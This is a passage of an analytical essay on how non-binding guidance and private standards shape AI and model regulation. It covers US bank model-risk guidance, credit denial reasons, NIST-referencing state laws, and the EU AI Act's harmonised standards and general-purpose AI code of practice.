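Lawyers add to the pressure to follow guidance, because an agency's published view is the best available prediction of what it will do. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that some regarded the consumer bureau's guidance as "functionally mandatory" despite its disclaimers. Customers also pass the pressure on to their suppliers. For example, a bank that expects questions from an examiner will ask its software suppliers for the answers, and a supplier must provide them to make the sale, even if no regulator has ever contacted it.

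Fear of the regulator may not fully explain why organizations follow guidance. Chen, in *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, replies to Parrillo that schools have closely followed federal guidance on language and sexual harassment, although the office that issued it doesn't enforce it through lawsuits. If an agency withdraws its guidance, firms that complied out of fear can stop, but people who came to see the practice as part of doing their job properly will probably continue.

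### Model risk at banks

US bank regulators can act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, but Congress never specified what that phrase means for a statistical model that approves loans or detects fraud. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave their interpretation in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter.

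The two agencies divided validation, the work of checking a model, into three core elements. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. To evaluate its conceptual soundness, validators ask whether the theory, variables and data make sense, for example whether borrowers from a boom decade resemble current applicants. In ongoing monitoring, while the model is in use, they check that the incoming data are still accurate, compare the results with another model's, and find out why loan officers keep overriding it. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of 1,000 borrowers would default, the prediction was right, and borrowers default independently, there would usually be between 19 and 41 defaults, so 50 would be a reason to investigate.

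The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in approving it and have enough influence to get it changed. They expected banks to keep an inventory of all their models, review each at least once a year and demand evidence from vendors about how their products worked.

Many of these practices were already common in the industry, as the agencies noted in 2011, and the guidance extended them to the rest of the banks. The Federal Reserve issued it for both banks and the supervisors assessing them, so both worked from the same document. Examiners could also ask for specific records, namely an inventory and a set of validation reports. The OCC later added a booklet on model risk to its examiners' handbook, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017.

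Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) confirms that banks and their service providers relied heavily on the 2011 guidance. That guidance recommended an annual review, which could simply affirm earlier work. In October 2025, the OCC told small banks in *Model Risk Management* (2025) that they could decide how often to validate their models, and that its guidance did not require validation every year. The OCC would hardly have needed to explain this unless some bankers or examiners had been treating annual validation as compulsory, though the bulletin doesn't show how many had.

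On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also rescinded the examiners' booklet and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The replacement, published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old title and three elements of validation but is much looser.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
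|---|---|---|
| Force | All banks should bring their policies into line with it | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least annually | Depends on the model and how it changes |
| Independent validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
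| Model inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded, along with AI agents |

In 2011 the agencies told banks to keep an inventory. Fifteen years later the practice had spread so far that the agencies could describe it, in the entry on inventories, as something banks do.

The promise not to criticise banks may change less than it appears to. In 2021 the agencies adopted regulations that limited their use of guidance in much the same way, yet SR 11-7 remained the standard text for another five years. In a footnote to the 2026 guidance, they also reserve the right to act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They could therefore still act against a bank that stopped validating its models. It would be hard to explain what a safe bank does without describing something like the three elements.

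Bank examiners have less power than before. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. But examiners are asking more questions about AI. They had begun raising it in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

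In November the OCC issued a framework for examiners on "Super Intelligence", the term it has used for AI since an executive order published in October (OCC, 2026). The framework covers much of what the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include testing, documentation and "independent challenge", which closely resembles the 2011 idea. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves.

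Nine days later the law firm Morrison Foerster sent clients a seven-minute summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The summary repeats that the framework creates no expectations, but adds that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. It then lists what a bank "may" document or test under each component, which a compliance officer could quickly turn into a checklist.

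### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, has required lenders to give refused applicants the "specific reasons" for the decision or tell them that they can request the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act and binds lenders, a lender must give the principal reasons and can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. Lenders usually send the reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice.

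When a scoring model makes the decision, someone has to work out the principal reasons for it. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, and the other with the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. The lender in the earlier example, which approved anyone with 320 points, could get different reasons from the two methods if the applicants who just passed had the averages below.

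| Fact | Refused applicant | All applicants | Gap | Applicants who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96 | 120 | −24 | 108 | −12 |
| Years at current address | 30 | 90 | −60 | 45 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −30 | −30 | −33 | −27 |
| Total, with the 200 points | 266 | 380 | −114 | 320 | −54 |

The main reason is her short stay at her address if she is compared with all applicants, and it is the missed payment if she is compared with those who narrowly passed. If the model used only three facts, she would probably hear about all of them. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so when a model has hundreds of variables, the choice of method can determine which reasons she learns about.

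Machine-learning models don't assign fixed points to each fact, so credit modellers often use feature-attribution methods such as SHAP. SHAP starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's facts one at a time, and records how the prediction changes. Because the changes depend on the order, it averages them over all possible orders. Suppose the average score is 400 and this applicant's is 300. Revealing only her income lowers the prediction to 380, and revealing only her address lowers it to 370. Income therefore accounts for 20 points if it is revealed first and 70 if it is revealed second, an average of 45. Address accounts for 30 or 80, an average of 55. Together, the two averages equal the 100-point gap between her score and the average score. For a simple points system, SHAP in its usual form gives the same gaps as the commentary's comparison with all applicants, which makes it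 easy to defend as an extension of accepted practice.

Modellers then translate variables into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear in the letter. This step also involves choices, such as how to group the variables. If income lowered an applicant's score by 20 points and twelve variables about card use lowered it by 5 points each, income is the largest single item. But if the lender groups the card variables under one code, card use comes first with 60 points.

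The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act against many lenders, addressed these practices in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give specific reasons and can't use the model's opacity as an excuse. A footnote warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation. Circular 2023-03 said a lender could not tick the nearest box on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if that box didn't describe the real reason. For example, if the algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

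Both circulars rejected the reading, which many lenders must have found convenient, that a generic phrase from an official form was specific enough. They didn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. A modeller who used SHAP had to consider whether its output was accurate for the lender's model, as well as whether it produced four plausible phrases.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 circulars, along with many other guidance documents issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025). Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 circular, and the bureau's own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes the 2022 one. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that firms have no legitimate interest in relying on guidance that went beyond the law, and that lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance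 burdens.

The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or its commentary. The bureau did not say that generic reasons were now acceptable, and applicants can still sue. The National Consumer Law Center, which publishes manuals for consumers' lawyers, released a paper the next day on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn documents. Lawyers on the industry's side discussed what the withdrawal might mean for the bureau's enforcement priorities on The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Regulatory Rollback* (2025). Both reactions are reasonable, because a judge can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive, but the bureau is now less likely to pursue a lender that uses vague codes.

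### The NIST framework in state law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal laboratory agency that develops measurements and standards but doesn't police companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. The framework groups AI risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation choose what suits it. State legislators then gave the framework legal consequences, which NIST could not have done itself.

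Colorado acted first, with a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems. Companies that used such systems for decisions about jobs, loans or housing had to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. They could show this with a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law also exempted a bank if its examiners applied published guidance at least as strict as the state's requirements, so Colorado's legislators were willing to accept federal guidance in place of state law.

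None of this took effect, because the legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and that it applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law passed by 57–6 and 34–1, according to LawFuel, which lists programmes aligned with the NIST framework among the things removed. The new law also removed the duty of reasonable care and the legal defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The privacy campaign group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements.

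The new Colorado law also contains ambiguous terms. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, and a person who gets a bad outcome can ask for "meaningful human review". The state attorney general must issue rules on "materially influence" by 1 January, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. New York City's narrow definition of "substantially assist" shows how much can depend on such rules. Without the NIST framework to point to, companies in Colorado will have to wait for the rules or interpret the terms themselves.

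Texas kept its reference to NIST. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's safe harbours include substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. But the passage DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way for a company to discover its own violation. On that reading, the defence protects a company only if it both follows the framework and finds the problem itself, while DLA Piper's summary suggests that following the framework is enough. A company that relied on the summary might have no defence if a customer found the problem first.

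It is also unclear what complying with the profile means, because it lists more than 200 suggested actions and expects organisations to choose among them according to their circumstances. A consultant, an auditor or the company's own staff will have to decide how many amount to "substantial" compliance. The Texas defence follows the most recent version, so NIST can change the defence by revising the profile, without a vote in Texas. Such revisions can be political. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework.

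### What *Loper Bright* changed

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is careful, consistent and well reasoned. Congress can also give an agency discretion, and the Court cited "appropriate" and "reasonable" as statutory words that leave an agency some flexibility.

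The ruling mostly affects regulations. The Supreme Court had already held in 2000 and 2001 that informal documents such as opinion letters generally didn't qualify for *Chevron* deference, so SR 11-7 and the CFPB's circulars were unlikely to qualify, though Regulation B was likely to. State courts interpreting the Texas or Colorado statutes follow their own states' rules on deference.

The decision arguably weakens technical readings. Suppose an applicant claims that neither of the commentary's two methods yields "specific reasons" when the model is a neural network. Before 2024 a lender could have answered that an agency had approved the method and that it was reasonable. Now the judge has to decide whether it is right. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still protects anyone who relied in good faith on an official interpretation from liability, even if a court later rejects that interpretation.

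The opposing argument is that private readings now have more influence. An agency that can't count on a judge's support may decide that a detailed regulation isn't worth years of work, and companies will then turn to NIST, vendors and their own lawyers. A judge who has to form an independent view of a technical term will need expert witnesses, who will describe what the industry does. Before the ruling, CEI's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* predicted instead that agencies would rely more on guidance if *Chevron* fell, to avoid the formal procedure. CEI is a think tank that favours less regulation. The consumer bureau and the bank regulators have since relied less on guidance, though a change of president explains that better than a change of doctrine.

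The argument that private actors will have more room seems stronger, at least for the next several years. *Loper Bright* matters only once somebody sues, and few of the people affected do. Banks seldom take their examiners to court, so SR 11-7 would probably have had much the same history with or without *Loper Bright*. Stiglitz's doubts about whether deference rules change the results of cases also support this view.

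### What firms did after the withdrawals

No public data exist on what lenders put in their notices after May 2025, or on how banks have changed their validation work since April 2026. Adverse action notices go to individual applicants, and model inventories are confidential. The available information comes mostly from people who sell advice, and they tend to recommend continuing as before. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still govern the AI systems that the new guidance leaves out.

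Even good data on credit notices would be hard to interpret, because lenders that still gave detailed reasons might be following the withdrawn circulars or just obeying Regulation B. The annual review of models would be a better test, since for most banks it appeared only in guidance. (The largest banks must also validate models under binding capital rules.) If mid-sized banks still review every model each year in 2028, when examiners no longer ask for it, the likely reasons will be habit and professional opinion. If they cut their validation teams within a budget cycle or two, they had probably been doing the reviews out of fear of examiners.

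For credit, a researcher could collect notices from before and after the withdrawal and count how often lenders use the stock phrases from the sample form. Consumer lawyers have such notices on file.

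## Who writes the standards that give the EU AI Act its detail

Private bodies write the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. These standards carry more legal weight than SR 11-7, the non-binding US guidance on model risk that banks followed for fifteen years, because a system that meets them is presumed to conform to the requirements they cover. A committee's reading of a word like "appropriate" can therefore settle who has to prove what before any judge has interpreted the word.

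### From a broad duty to a legal presumption

An AI system counts as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or if it is a safety part of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety check. For these systems, Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. None of these articles specifies an error rate or a test method.

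The Act leaves the missing detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts each standard. The national bodies then collect public comments and vote, and the Commission decides whether to cite the result in the Official Journal.

Following a standard is voluntary, but in practice it can be the only way to demonstrate compliance, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the Act, the provider of a facial recognition or other biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has applied the harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission.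 Otherwise an outside inspection body has to examine it. So the committee's work partly determines whether anyone outside the company examines a facial recognition system before it goes on sale.

If the committee fails to deliver the standards, Article 41 lets the European Commission write "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

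### Private texts that form part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it can interpret harmonised standards. James Elliott Construction, an Irish firm, had built a youth centre in Dublin and blamed the cracks in it on stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. A European standard covered that kind of stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the standard's effect. The Court held that a standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law even though a private body drafts it, because the Commission starts the work, monitors it and controls publication.

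The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish judges when they decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was fit for its purpose. By analogy, a provider that followed every AI standard might still lose a claim for damages, though no court has ruled on that.

People should be able to read the law that governs them, but standards bodies earn money by selling copies. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, and it refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) the Court ruled for the non-profits, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of EU law.

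The Court did not say whether the public may also see how a committee arrived at its text. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this gap in April 2026 in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission holds that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and agendas are not EU law. It also says it must refuse access to them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

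That reading of the judgment is coherent, but it gives outsiders access to the file only after the committee has made its choices. Until then, their main opportunity to comment is the public enquiry on a nearly finished draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing for the first AI Act standard, offered the draft from €149.80 and took comments until 20 April 2026.

### Seven observers and a checklist

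Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission about the committee in December 2024. The European Commission (2025) answered that it was following this work far more closely than usual, and that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, which requires "detailed monitoring", and opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory complained to her in July 2025. The Commission's reply to her, dated 12 February 2026, is the fullest public account of how it supervises the committee.

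Seven officials have registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, five of them from the regulation and compliance unit of the Commission's AI Office. They attend plenary, working group and task group meetings, explain the Act to the experts and warn them about problems that would lead the Commission to reject a text. They don't draft or vote, but not having a vote probably doesn't reduce their influence much, because every expert knows that the officials' department will later decide whether the standard gets its legal effect. Seven people is a small team for the job, since Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 JTC 21 standards and reports under development.

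In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including staff of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the draft harmonised standards together. They found that the technical requirements had the wrong level of detail, and that there were problems with the standards' scope and how they fitted together. They used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for outside consultants. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain tests that others can reproduce, and set requirements for products rather than for companies and their competence. It should also avoid interpreting the law.

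The ban on interpretation is hard to take literally, because turning "appropriate accuracy" into a reproducible test seems to require interpreting the phrase. The checklist reflects an older assumption. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) describes it as the idea that the EU institutions take the political decisions and leave the standards bodies only "purely technical" ones. Anjinho rejected that assumption for AI when she opened her inquiry. She pointed out that the Commission had asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights, so CEN and CENELEC would have to make discretionary choices about how much protection is enough.

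By 2026 the Commission acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting of standards. It still maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard was properly developed and matches the law. That division of labour is workable for toys, but whether it is workable for human oversight of a hiring tool depends on where one draws the line between legal and technical questions.

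### Article 17, from statute to standard

The Commission's influence is clearest in its treatment of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. Adopting it for Article 17 would have saved the committee a great deal of work, and companies could already be certified to it. The Commission ruled it out because of "foundational differences" in the standard's idea of risk and its overall objective.

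ISO management standards and the AI Act define risk differently. In the ISO standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, in practice on what the organisation wants to achieve. In the Act, it is the probability of harm combined with its severity, where the relevant harm is to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a vendor's hiring software marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. Under ISO's definition, the vendor's staff could record a small risk, because few rejected applicants would ever find out and sue. Under the Act, they have to consider the jobs those applicants miss out on, however unlikely a lawsuit is. Companies following ISO/IEC 42001 also assess how their AI affects people, but they treat the result as one input to managing the organisation.

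BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the requirements of Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. The last column of the table adds examples of questions that Article 17 leaves open.

| Article 17 asks for | ISO 9001 offers | ISO/IEC 42001 offers | The article leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing | Who approves it and when they revisit it |
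| Design checks and validation for each system | General rules for making products | Process rules, with controls the company selects | Which checks a system must pass before release |
| Data management | Nothing | Controls the company selects | Which controls are compulsory |
| Monitoring after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | What to measure and how often |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing | Who inside the company must raise the alarm |
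| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing | Who is responsible for it |

The monitoring row shows how much can depend on the standard. Article 17 requires the provider to have a system for monitoring after sale in line with Article 72, under which it must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, in proportion to the risks. For the hiring vendor, the most useful data, on who got interviews and jobs, belong to its customers. The Act doesn't specify whether the vendor must obtain them by contract, whether a yearly review is enough, or what result should lead it to change the software. A vendor with only ISO/IEC 42001 to go by could evaluate its own organisation, for instance by checking that staff had finished their training and that internal audits took place on time, and learn nothing about the applicants.

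The committee wrote EN 18286 to address Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems. A harmonised standard normally ends with an annex that pairs its clauses with provisions of the law, and the presumption of conformity extends only as far as those pairings. When the drafters pair a clause with the duty to monitor after sale, they in effect decide that a vendor who satisfies the clause has met that duty unless an authority can prove otherwise.

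The drafters also settled several design questions that the Act had left open. BSI presents EN 18286 as a separate layer built for the Act's purposes, rather than an add-on for companies that already use ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001. The drafters wrote one text for every sector, so the same standard serves a hiring vendor and a maker of medical software. They addressed it to providers of AI systems generally, although Article 17 binds only providers of high-risk systems. Customers might well ask vendors of low-risk software for it anyway, as banks asked their suppliers for model validation.

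The most important choice was to separate management procedures from substantive requirements. EN 18286 belongs to a suite in which other standards cover subjects such as risk management and conformity assessment. The hiring vendor could therefore gain the presumption of conformity for its procedures before any cited standard specified how accurate its software must be. A text that covers every sector can hardly set one error rate or review interval for all of them, so the vendor will probably set its own interval, document it and show that it kept to it.

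In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, whose experts helped draft the standard, welcomes it for turning legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. Edelman's research is a reason for caution, because judges in her sample often took the existence of a procedure as proof that it worked. An auditor can easily verify that a quarterly review took place, but it is harder to verify that the review would have caught the problem with career breaks. If this is a fault, the legislature is partly responsible, because Article 17 asks for written policies, procedures and instructions. Most Annex III systems will not even have an outside auditor, since the provider checks its own quality management system against the article.

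### Who sits on JTC 21

The Commission told Anjinho that it has no official statistics on how many members of JTC 21 come from industry, consultancies, public authorities, universities or civil society. Its officials can log on to the committee's platform, but the membership list there shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also forbids members who use information from the meetings to reveal other participants' identities or employers without prior consent.

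Two attempts to count the committee's members reached opposite results. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants around the end of 2024 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, with 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. In March 2025 the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the replies show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

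The methods differ in ways that could produce this gap. Corporate Europe Observatory, as an outsider, had no official list, so its 143 people are those it could identify, and it chose each person's category itself. The questionnaire relied on members to respond and describe themselves, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to fill it in. The Commission's reply doesn't give the number of responses or the share of each group, and the full results are on the committee's closed platform. In the survey's favour, a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group, so industry had no obvious role in framing the questions.

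The biggest difference between the two counts may be how they treat "independents". A self-employed consultant with technology companies as clients could count as independent in the survey and as a consultant in the campaigners' count. Suppose that Corporate Europe Observatory put 79 of its 143 people, or 55%, with companies and consultancies. If eight of those 79 had called themselves independent in the questionnaire, 72 of the 143 would be outside industry by the survey's definition, and both claims would be true of the same committee. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for members' affiliations and consultants' clients, which would resolve this.

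Headcount is a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and receives EU money to do so, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group. In *prEN 18286*, adamleonsmith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that may comment on drafts, among them ETUC and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but the money has to cover all their work on standards, from prams to machinery.

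Drafting takes years of meetings, and the Commission names the length of the process and the cost of taking part as the main difficulties for these groups. A large company can assign an engineer to one standard for as long as it takes. The pressure to finish can also reduce participation. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups of experts to complete the most delayed drafts, and allowed standards to be published after a successful public enquiry without the usual separate final vote.

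### A late committee moves the law

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the experts began work while the law's text was still changing. The standards were due in April 2025, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. A revised request that year gave the committee more time, but it missed the new deadline too.

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described this as requiring providers to apply the rules only when the necessary tools were in place. That condition would have tied the start of a public law to the pace of a private committee, but the proposal also set final dates after which the rules would apply regardless.

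Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept fixed dates. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Its recitals cite the late standards as a reason, along with late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. Legislators seldom acknowledge so plainly that a technical body affected the law, as the committee did here by not having the standards ready.

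The delay will have effects after 2027, because the high-risk rules largely exempt systems already on the market. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The same regulation lets all small and medium-sized enterprises meet Article 17 in a simplified way that had been open only to the very smallest. Many small AI vendors may therefore never need the full quality management system that the committee spent years describing.

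EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, came soon after the postponement. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and that the Official Journal published the decision citing it on 14 October. The Commission announced this on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Providers have more than a year to adapt to the standard before Article 17 applies to them.

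### A shell with a soft inside

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and a "softer belly" of technical standards. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, they see threats to both the substance of the law and its legitimacy. They trace much of the trouble to the decision to treat AI systems as products, when many of them do the work of a bureaucracy, such as deciding who gets a benefit or a job.

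*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that before the AI Act, harmonised standards and the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU rules, had never been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Two laboratories measuring how much nickel a toy releases should get the same answer, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a caseworker can really overrule a benefits algorithm. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that legislators, not standards bodies, should define fundamental rights and ethical values, and that laws should be detailed enough to leave those bodies little discretion.

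Legitimacy depends partly on who can complain. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act, unlike the GDPR, gives individuals no right of redress, which makes the Court of Justice a less certain backstop. In *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court corrected the credit industry's practices because, in each, a refused applicant had gone to court over her own case. Under the AI Act, someone turned down by a hiring tool can complain to a market surveillance authority but cannot bring a comparable claim that the provider broke Article 17. If EN 18286 is too loose an interpretation of that article, an unusually determined authority may be needed to bring the question before a judge.

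The Commission replies that it controls both ends of the process because it writes the request and decides whether to cite the resulting standards. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard afterwards. The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 supports its claim of control. The Commission turned down a ready-made standard because the text reflected a misreading of the law, even though the committee was already late. The right to object offers weaker protection because it applies only after a standard has taken effect.

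Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviews their work before approving it. She still stressed the importance of transparency and suggested several ways to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, repeats the request for more transparency, but an ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act on it.

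The Commission had already resisted Corporate Europe Observatory's main proposal, to apply rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. It said that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that such a requirement would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a good argument against copying all of those rules, but a duty to disclose affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission's rules already let companies sit on expert groups as openly declared representatives.

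The Commission could also ask for a breakdown of members by employer. Its request to CEN and CENELEC already requires them to report every six months on how they have secured balanced participation, and it could add the breakdown to that requirement. It will have an early opportunity under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which requires it to request further standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and older product laws.

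## Who wrote the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and what it decided

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own duties under the AI Act. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, when no harmonised standard for them existed. The Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap, and thirteen outside experts wrote it between autumn 2024 and July 2025. They published three drafts, so anyone can compare the versions, which outsiders can't do with JTC 21's early drafts.

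### What the Act requires and what signing brings

Article 53 requires nearly all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Neither article specifies how much risk is acceptable, which tests count as an evaluation or what makes cybersecurity adequate.

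Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may invite providers and others to help write them. It then assesses the result with the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), written for members of the European Parliament, explains that the Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU. If there had been no adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

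A provider that signs may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. But signing gives it no presumption of conformity, so it could follow every measure in the code and still have to persuade the AI Office that it complies. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote in the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

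The practical benefits of signing the code are easier to see. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, say signatories may face fewer audits and less friction with regulators. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes in *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

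The code has 40 measures in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some make a legal duty very concrete. For the documentation required by Article 53, the transparency chapter offers a form that the European Commission (2025) describes as user-friendly. For copyright, signatories promise that their web crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Marcelin and Apraxine note that its inventors never meant it for reserving copyright. Rights-holders find it too limited, but they have not agreed on a replacement, and one researcher listed six alternatives. The drafters made robots.txt the minimum and added that signatories must also respect "other appropriate machine-readable protocols", leaving open which ones are appropriate.

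### Thirteen drafters and three drafts

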